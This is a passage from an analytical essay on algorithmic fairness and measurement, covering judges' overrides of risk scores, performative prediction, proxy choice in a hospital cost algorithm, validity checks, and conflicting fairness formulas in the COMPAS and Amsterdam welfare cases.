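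Virginia's experience with risk scores at sentencing suggests that not every override is a mistake that better compliance would fix. The state introduced the scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison, and judges still made the final decision.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore did respond to the tool's recommendations, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after the tool was introduced. Sentences became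 shorter for people with low scores and longer for those with high scores, but the overall use of incarceration stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended.

One reason was that judges went easy on young people. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for lighter sentences, because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac infer that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of deliberate leniency for prediction errors. That would include the New York bail simulation, whose gains would shrink if judges there also released some risky defendants deliberately.

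A defender of formalization can reply that in the New York City and Kentucky data the tools treated people equally and the judges did not, so courts should require judges to follow the tools more closely. Stevenson and Doleac agree that a risk score is unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for deviating from it. But stricter adherence would also remove the leniency that judges show young people. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence to the recommendations and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. A legislature might accept that tradeoff, but it would first have to know about it, and the tool's accuracy and fairness figures wouldn't show it.

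Judges sometimes override a tool only because they misunderstand it. In his conversation with Hendrix, Ben Green said that tools can meet the usual measures of accuracy and fairness and still fail because the intended users misread the information or don't want it. So a designer needs to ask judges why they override the tool before deciding how to treat overrides.

### How a score changes the court around it

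The ripple effect trap concerns how a tool changes the court and the people who come before it. The simplest change is that people learn to game the measure. Selbst and colleagues mention COMPAS, a commercial risk score based partly on a questionnaire, which asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested. People can easily guess that a low number helps them. If the designers trained the tool on honest answers, dishonest ones make its estimates wrong.

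In Kentucky's scoring table, which McKay reproduces, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two points. If officials relied on the defendant's word for this, someone with 15 points could deny the history, fall to 13, and move from high risk to moderate, which carried a recommendation of no money bail. Defendants couldn't hide a previous conviction this way, because officials can look it up. But if a designer responds by using only official records, the score depends more heavily on who was arrested and prosecuted in the past.

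New tools also give people a chance to defend or extend their power, which the computer scientist Rob Kling called reinforcement politics. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, the sociologist Steve Barley observed radiologists and technicians using them in an existing struggle over who could run the machine and interpret its images. A risk score could set off similar arguments among judges, clerks and technical experts. Control of the score can also pass to people with other aims. Selbst and colleagues imagine a town that adopts a score to reduce its jail population, then elects a government that wants to use it to keep people in jail. The new government could do this without retraining the model, by lowering the score at which the tool recommends detention.

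The effect doesn't always favor the people who wrote the rules. Virginia's risk score for sex offenders was used only to lengthen recommended sentences for those at high risk, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac speculate that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they sentenced leniently reoffended. This explanation fits Albright's findings on bail.

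The third change is in what the institution values. American criminal law recognizes several purposes of punishment, including retribution, rehabilitation and incapacitation (preventing crimes by locking up the person who might commit them). A score for the risk of reoffending measures only what matters for incapacitation. Selbst and colleagues worry that judges will come to favor incapacitation because it has a score, perhaps without noticing.

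Virginia provides a partial test, because the score conflicted with the tradition of leniency toward young defendants. After the state introduced it, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the score. Judges therefore kept most of their old practice, although the change still put some young people in prison who would otherwise have stayed out. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The effect was weaker than the crowding out that Selbst and colleagues feared, at least where judges are free to ignore the score.

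### Modeling the response

People who defend formalization don't have to assume that the world stands still. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general model of predictions that change what they predict. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it satisfies this condition:

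θ* minimizes the expected loss on data drawn from D(θ*)

Once people have responded to the model, no other model would predict their behavior better, so retraining on the new data leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose a court forecasts what share of defendants will miss their hearings and uses the forecast to decide how much to spend on reminders and bus fares. If it spent nothing, 30% would miss their hearings. For each percentage point in the forecast, the court funds enough help to lower the true share by half a point.

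| Round | Forecast | Share who then miss court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.75% |
| Stable point | 20% | 20% |

The court retrains on the latest result in each round, and its forecasts approach 20%, where the forecast matches the true share. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. If raising the forecast by one percentage point lowered the true share by more than one point, the forecasts would swing more widely in every round.

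A stable point isn't necessarily a good outcome. The first forecast was wrong by 15 points, but it got more people to court than the accurate one, at a higher cost. A model can also become accurate by doing harm. If a school withdraws help from a student because it predicts the student will fail, the student may then fail, and the prediction will look correct. The objective rewards agreement between the forecast and the result, so a designer who cares which result occurs has to include that in the objective too.

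### Fair lending rules and later credit scores

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues studied how a fairness rule in lending affects the people it is supposed to help, one step after the decision. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so a loan can leave someone worse off than a refusal would.

If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects to profit only from people whose chance of repayment is above 80%. Without a fairness rule, it lends only to them.

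If a rule makes the bank lend to more people in a disadvantaged group, the effect depends on how likely the extra borrowers are to repay. If a hundred of them each have a 70% chance of repaying, about 70 will gain 75 points on their credit scores and 30 will lose 150, an average gain of 7.5 points. The bank loses money on these loans, but the borrowers benefit on average. If the rule also makes the bank lend to a hundred people with a 60% chance, their scores fall by an average of 15 points. A designer who looked only at approval rates would count both cases as progress.

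Liu and colleagues examined demographic parity, which here means approving the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, which means approving the same share of those in each group who would repay. They showed that either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed and how borrowers' gains and losses compare. A bank that maximized profit would not lower the average, provided that defaults hurt the bank, relative to its gains from repaid loans, at least as much as they hurt borrowers relative to theirs. Someone who chooses a fairness rule for a group's benefit therefore has to estimate how the resulting loans will affect that group. The finding doesn't show that such rules usually do harm, since a group can also lose by having too few loans.

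I think this is the best reply to the ripple effect argument, because it uses mathematics to find a harm that the original fairness formulas don't capture. The critics can accept it without giving up their position, since Liu and colleagues found the harm by widening what the model covers.

### Responses that the models leave out

The lending model includes only one response, the change in a borrower's score after repayment or default. It leaves out competing banks and borrowers who change their behavior to qualify. Performative prediction is broader and can cover any response that shows up in the data, including lies on a questionnaire and judges' decisions to release more people.

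Even so, D(θ) doesn't fully describe Kentucky's experience, because it makes the response depend on the model alone. The predictions stayed the same in 2011, but judges changed their decisions because the law added a recommendation. Over the following years, they returned to their old habits. A modeler could add the recommendation and the passage of time to the formula, but each addition needs evidence about how people respond, and the court may not have that evidence until it has used the tool on real defendants.

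Changes in values are harder to handle. In the basic model, the data can change, but the loss function, which defines what counts as a bad result, stays fixed. Großmann describes "performative target shift", in which an AI system influences the values by which people later judge it. In his example, everyday contact with AI systems could make people more willing to accept such systems acting on their own.

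The comparison of bail policies in the previous section shows why this is a problem. Replacing the risk tool with presumptive release spared 70 people a needless stay in jail and added 120 missed court dates. Suppose that, before adopting the tool, the town's residents think one needless jailing is as bad as two missed dates. By that standard presumptive release is better, since 70 × 2 = 140, which is more than 120. The town adopts the tool anyway, and every month the court publishes the number of missed dates but not the number of needless jailings, which nobody can observe directly. After ten years with the tool, residents think one needless jailing is only as bad as one missed date. By that standard the tool is better, since 70 is less than 120.

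A mathematician could let the loss function change with the model and look for a stable point where the tool and the residents' values no longer change each other. That would describe how the town arrived at its view, but choosing whether to judge the tool by the old values or the new ones would still require a reason from outside the model. Someone has to find out whether residents learned something about crime over the ten years or just got used to the number they were shown.

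### Bringing at least one person inside the boundary

In their 2019 paper, Selbst and colleagues base their remedy on heterogeneous engineering, an idea from the sociologist John Law. An engineer who works this way plans for the people around a machine as well as its parts. A phone, for instance, needs a network, a company to run it and agreed standards before anyone can make a call. Selbst and colleagues concede that a model of everyone involved with a risk score would lose the benefits of abstraction. They ask designers to include at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution, a rule or a human decision.

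For a pretrial score, the natural choice is the judge's decision, because it comes between the recommendation and jail. Even this one addition requires many estimates. To predict how New York's judges will respond to a recommendation for release, a designer might want 45 separate rates, one for each combination of five boroughs, three classes of charge and three racial or ethnic groups. Some combinations will have few cases. The rates also change over time. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of release recommendations that Queens judges followed in violent felony cases fell from 38% to 27%. A single citywide rate would be easier to estimate, but it would hide the differences that undermine the guarantee.

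Designers can also include the effect of the decision in the objective. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge doesn't intervene. Imai and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure whether intervening would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without cash bail. With cash bail, the first one's chance falls to 10% and the second one's stays at 40%. They have the same risk score, but the judge has a reason to require cash bail only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which account for what would happen under either decision and can include the regret of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

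Rating how good or bad the result of each decision would be takes more value judgments than a risk score. Utah's judges choose among four decisions, and after each one the person either is or isn't rearrested, so even the simplest version needs eight ratings. The paper doesn't build such a score for any court, so someone would still have to choose the numbers.

A pilot study can show which parts of the court a designer can't leave out. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilots, which can reveal before full adoption whether judges will follow the tool. Kentucky's early results suggest that a pilot of a few months is too short, and that the court should keep recording overrides by group for as long as it uses the score. The designer should also say which decision a fairness guarantee covers. New York's agency can truthfully claim nearly equal rates for Black, Hispanic and white people in its tool's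 release recommendations, but not in the judges' release decisions.

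## Choosing what to measure in place of the value

After deciding which people and decisions the objective covers, the designer has to pick a measurable proxy for the value, such as medical spending in place of need or a count of insults in place of harm. Training then brings the model's outputs closer to the proxy, whether or not the proxy tracks the value.

### From a broad idea to a count

Social scientists have been measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology for decades. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI systems should learn from them, and adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

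- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody could observe.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as a classifier, or instructions for human annotators with a rule for combining their answers.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Their main example is chatbot text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. The researchers narrow it by choosing some groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Their working definition is text that has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Annotators could easily disagree about what fits that definition, so the researchers use linguistics and social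 psychology to find patterns that people can recognize in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They count each pattern in each output and add up the counts.

Each of these choices leaves something out, as five invented outputs show.

| Chatbot output | Animal | Object | Disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares women drivers to sheep, then to furniture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
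| Calls a man in a wheelchair "inspirational" for buying groceries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a slur for disabled people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compares immigrants to rats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps a woman write about coworkers who compared women to cows, dogs and doormats | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The comparison of immigrants to rats scores zero because immigrants weren't among the chosen groups. The slur and the patronizing praise score zero because neither matches a pattern. The last output helps one of the people the measure is supposed to protect, but it has the highest total because the patterns don't account for who is speaking or why. If a developer used the total as a penalty, training would discourage that reply more than any other. Wallach and colleagues warn of this kind of censorship.

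Researchers lose more of the value when they build the instrument. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. A team that hires only one kind of annotator misses what the others would have noticed. The researchers also have to choose which outputs to score. A sample of ordinary conversations shows what a typical user is likely to see, while a sample of deliberate attacks is more useful to someone building a filter, so neither result can replace the other.

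Developers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, came with only general definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. A reward model fitted to annotators' judgments of which answer is better has the same gap if nobody has defined "better".

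### Eight checks on a proxy

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings together eight checks from political science, education and psychology that can show when a model's labels are wrong. Testing how well the model predicts those labels can't show this. One of the checks tests reliability, or whether a measurement gives the same result twice. The other seven test validity, or whether it measures the right thing and is useful. The signs of failure below come from that paper and from Wallach and colleagues.

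| Check | Question to ask | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the number stay the same when the thing measured hasn't changed? | A respected teacher scores 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Does the measure look reasonable to people who know the subject? | A colleague notices that a count of demeaning text ignores slurs |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | A reoffending score relies on arrests, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that led to none |
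| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | A teacher scores badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Is it really tracking something else? | A count of demeaning text is almost identical to a count of hostile text |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs aren't equally healthy |
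| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what researchers already know? | Demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, but outputs with high counts attract no more than others |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use the numbers? | Teachers "teach to the test" and schools manipulate their scores |

The teachers' scores come from value-added models, which estimate how effective a teacher is from changes in students' test results. Content validity takes the most work to check because the designer has to ask whether people dispute the concept, whether the measure uses the right ingredients, and whether it combines them correctly. In the invented outputs, ignoring slurs is a problem with the ingredients, and giving every comparison the same weight is a problem with how the measure combines them.

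Some of these checks take little work. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone paid a monthly salary of £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and then get too little in benefits. The developers could have found this before launch by shifting the start date a few days and seeing whether the claimant's calculated income changed.

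A check can also be falsely reassuring. The COMPAS risk score would probably agree with other scores that use arrests in place of crimes, and a designer who compared them might conclude that all were sound. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say definitively how much is enough. They ask for stronger evidence where the stakes are high, and for new checks whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context.

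### Predicting cost in place of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in effect checked the predictive validity of a commercial algorithm that many American hospitals were using to choose patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex health problems extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

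The algorithm's target was two steps away from the program's purpose. Ideally, a hospital would enroll the patients the program would help most. This benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developers then measured need by a patient's total medical costs in the following year, which insurance claims record in detail.

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, along with the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The developers had left race out of the inputs. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

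The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anemia than white patients with the same scores.

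The two results fit together because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference is $1,801 per year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other likely causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Making the cost predictions more accurate would not have fixed the problem, because even a perfect forecast of spending would reproduce the gap.

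The best-known result of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* is that the Black share of patients who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Secondary accounts often attribute this increase to the wrong change. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced it. The study's abstract can easily give the same impression, because the sentence after the two percentages attributes the bias to predicting cost.

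The figures come from a simulated exchange of patients. If a white patient with two chronic conditions scores just above the cutoff and a Black patient with five conditions scores just below it, the simulation gives the white patient's place to the Black patient. It repeats such exchanges until the Black and white patients at the margin are equally sick. It uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which no algorithm would know in advance, and it moves places only from white patients to Black patients. The result shows how large the disparity was at that cutoff, but it isn't a forecast of what a better target would achieve.

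To find that out, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on patients they had held back. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The last three columns describe the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
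|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, still far below 46.5%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The researchers acknowledge that a hospital running the program mainly to save money could therefore defend the cost target, but they add that such programs don't reduce costs overall.

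Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the paper's test the difference could be chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same risk scores. The two teams then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same kind of inputs and the same training process, and added no fairness penalty.

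This is strong evidence that a better proxy can remove most of a disparity, at least by the measure the researchers chose. But the count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor probably has fewer recorded diagnoses, so the count may still understate need among people with poor access to care. The researchers also did not test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

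### Who can dispute the definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that people who aren't engineers can dispute the definition if it is written down separately from the instrument. If the makers of the health algorithm had published the sentence "a patient's need is the amount that will be spent on her care next year", a nurse could have objected to it without knowing how the model worked. When a definition exists only in code and annotation rules, few people outside the engineering team can find it or object to it.

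*Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in New York City where 23 adults examined an existing definition of "erasure". The term covers speech that disempowers social groups by ignoring or denying differences between people, and the definition lists 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists or playing down its suffering. The participants agreed with most of the definition but disagreed with it on some borderline cases. For example, it lists denying people access as a pattern of erasure, but participants considered "This event is limited to women only" to be exclusion without erasure. They did see erasure in a version that told trans women to stay away and make their own spaces.

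They also found a gap that affects how to build the instrument. In one scenario, a chatbot wrote about a heterosexual couple whenever someone asked for a love story. One participant said this would be erasure if it still made that assumption after a hundred prompts. An instrument that scores one story at a time could score every story zero for erasure and miss the pattern.

People who know a subject from experience can also correct plain errors. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked 27 people from three communities (blind and low-vision people in Britain, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu) what makes a picture of a cultural artifact appropriate. For comparison, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o write criteria too. For a braille notetaker, an electronic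 device for reading and writing braille, GPT-4o required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The blind participants also had a preference that facts could not settle. Notetakers come with either a braille or an ordinary keyboard, and the participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind, partly because it fits their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

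A definition like that favors one side of a dispute, and critics of formalization object that every systematized concept does. Johnson and colleagues tried to avoid taking sides by omitting criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. But a picture passes if it meets every criterion on the list, so omitting the tape criterion means a cane with red tape can pass, which favors the participants who found it acceptable over those who didn't. Participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures they saw, so this problem wasn't rare, and the researchers concede that their approach may reproduce dominant views.

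Defenders can accept the objection. Wallach and colleagues say that measuring an abstract concept means choosing which of its meanings to include, and they would rather have people make that choice openly. That is a good reason to write definitions down, but openness didn't protect the patients in the health-care case. The use of cost was public. The Society of Actuaries had published an evaluation of how well ten widely used algorithms, including this one, predicted cost. Researchers found the bias when they compared the algorithm's scores with records of patients' health.

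People who dispute a definition may also lack the power to change it. Nguyen and colleagues did not give their participants final authority over the concept, because they wanted a measure that companies could apply on a large scale. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone deploys it, and auditors to record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.

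Even when a community gets the definition it wants, the tool used for measurement can misapply it. Johnson and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the communities' criteria to new pictures and compared its answers with those of the researcher who had led each group's workshops. The two agreed on whether a picture was appropriate in 78% to 88% of cases, depending on the object, but on whether the braille in a picture was validly formed in only 39%. The researcher rejected all 50 pictures of a Keralan racing boat, while GPT-4o accepted 17% of them.

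### Drafting definitions with AI

Systematizing a concept takes expertise and time, which is one reason developers skip it. In May 2026, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether language models could produce a usable draft. They had the models write a "concept specification", which describes a concept as a set of patterns. Each pattern has four parts:

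- a template, such as text that mentions a target group and expresses hate toward it
- definitions of the key terms
- slots, the parts of the template that can vary, with a list of values for each, so that "hate expression" might be a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison to disease
- the theories or official documents that justify including the pattern

The researchers compared two ways of using OpenAI's o3 model to produce specifications for two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. One used a single prompt. The other used several AI agents, which reviewed the literature, simulated a discussion among experts, and then drafted and criticized the specification in rounds. For reference, the researchers also converted definitions of both concepts from published papers into the same format by hand. One expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5,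 with 5 the best.

| | Single prompt | Several agents | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of measuring | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: ease of measuring | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: fine distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The agents' specifications were no better overall than those from the single prompt, but the agents left a record of how they reached their decisions. The published papers scored low partly because they weren't written as specifications. Both experts co-authored the study but had no part in producing the specifications.

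The main fault in the AI drafts was inconsistency. One specification defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics, but the slot's values omitted some of them and added migration status. An annotator who followed the values would measure something different from what was defined. Another draft reduced emotional support to a search for words such as "listen" and "understand", which is easy to apply but would miss most support and count some empty phrases as support. The o3 model was already a year old, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

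The researchers also measured how far two specifications of the same concept draw the same distinctions. They labeled the same texts under both, then tried to predict one set of labels from the other:

recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty that remains ÷ uncertainty at the start)

If a label applies to half of the texts, the uncertainty about it starts at 1 bit. If the other specification's labels reduce that to 0.6 bits, recoverability is 0.4. A score of 1 means that one set of labels fully determines the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other at all. The scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for digital empathy. A low score means that two detailed definitions of the same word can sort the same texts quite differently, though not that either definition is bad. This supports the objection that choosing a definition means taking a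 side.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether the specifications lead to better measurements, and they say that simulated experts can't replace real experts or the affected communities. Johnson and colleagues suggest a more limited use for AI drafts. They would show the drafts to the people concerned and hold full workshops when those people find that a draft gets the subject badly wrong.

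## Choosing between fairness formulas that conflict

People who agree on what a model should predict can still disagree about which of its error rates should be equal across groups. In the invented court, if two groups fail to appear at different rates, a tool with the same false positive rate for both, which matters to defendants, and the same precision, which matters to judges, will miss a larger share of one group's failures to appear.

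### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reduced the conflict to one equation, which follows from counting right and wrong flags. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the property that the tool predicts. The tool misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) of those pN people, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. It wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of everyone else, which adds (1 − p)N × FPR wrong flags. PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision, the share of flags that are correct. The tool therefore makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

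(1 − p)N × FPR = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the invented court, the base rate was 20%, precision was 60% and the false negative rate was 25%. The identity gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.125, which matches the false positive rate of 12.5% in the original count.

Suppose 40% of defendants in a second group would miss court. Their p/(1 − p) is 0.667 instead of 0.25, so at least one of the other three rates must differ from the first group's. The court can match any two of those rates across the groups, and the identity then determines the third.

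| | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (base rate 20%) | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Second group, if precision and false negative rate match | 60% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Second group, if both error rates match | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Second group, if precision and false positive rate match | 60% | 71.9% | 12.5% |

If the false positive rates differ, the harm falls on people in the second group who would have come to court. Chouldechova shows how to measure this harm when every flag brings a fixed penalty. If each flagged defendant spends 30 days in jail, those who would have appeared spend an average of 3.75 days in jail in the first group and 10 days in the second. If precision differs, flagged people have a 60% risk of failing to appear in one group and an 80% risk in the other, which gives judges a reason to treat them differently by group. If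 the false negative rates differ, the tool misses most of the people in the second group who fail to appear.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if every flag is correct. When every flag is correct, 1 − PPV is zero, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that give each person a probability of having some property instead of a yes-or-no flag. The first of their three conditions, calibration, requires that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the property, and likewise for every other score. The other two are balance conditions: people who have the property must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base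 rates or its predictions are perfect.

A little algebra shows why. In a calibrated tool, a group's scores add up to the number of members who have the property. If those members have an average score of y and the rest have an average score of x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores came about, so it applies equally to a human expert who estimates risks.

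### The dispute over COMPAS

This research grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses a questionnaire. In May 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) reports that, among defendants who weren't arrested in the two years after they were scored, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

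Both sides had their facts right. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. Changing the cutoff for a high-risk label couldn't have removed the conflict, since the identity relating these rates holds at every cutoff.

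The identity doesn't settle whether ProPublica or Northpointe was right about fairness. ProPublica's measure describes how the tool labels people who don't reoffend, and Northpointe's describes how a judge can interpret a label. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam faced the same choice with far more preparation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city started designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to pick out which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it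 investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and persuaded the city to run tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse's figures for the original model compare the same flags under four measures.

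| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the top three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate (1 minus precision), because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes.

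Lighthouse Reports doesn't list the base rates, but they follow from its figures. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation. Dividing 13.70 by 25.86 gives 53%, the share of Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation, so 47% did. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The remaining figures come from rounded counts per 1,000 people in each group.

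| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Merited investigation and flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Merited investigation but not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Didn't merit investigation but flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Didn't merit investigation and not flagged | 393 | 226 |

The false negative rates are therefore about 55.6% and 40.8%, and the identity reproduces both false positive rates:

Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

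Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439

This confirms that the published figures are consistent with each other, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because the base rates came from the false positive rates.

The figures also describe test data, not everyone who applies for welfare. Base rates of 47% and 60% are far above the roughly 7% of beneficiaries whom caseworkers had been flagging. The city admitted that "investigation worthy" was a partly subjective label. If caseworkers had applied it too readily to non-Dutch people, some of the gap between the base rates would come from a fault in the proxy.

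### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of being investigated without cause evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

That is a sensible reason to count wrongful investigations, but the false positive share divides them by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did merit investigation. With the base rates above, lowering the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7% would still have left false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. An applicant who had made no mistake would have been more likely to be investigated if she wasn't Dutch, even though the model passed the city's test.

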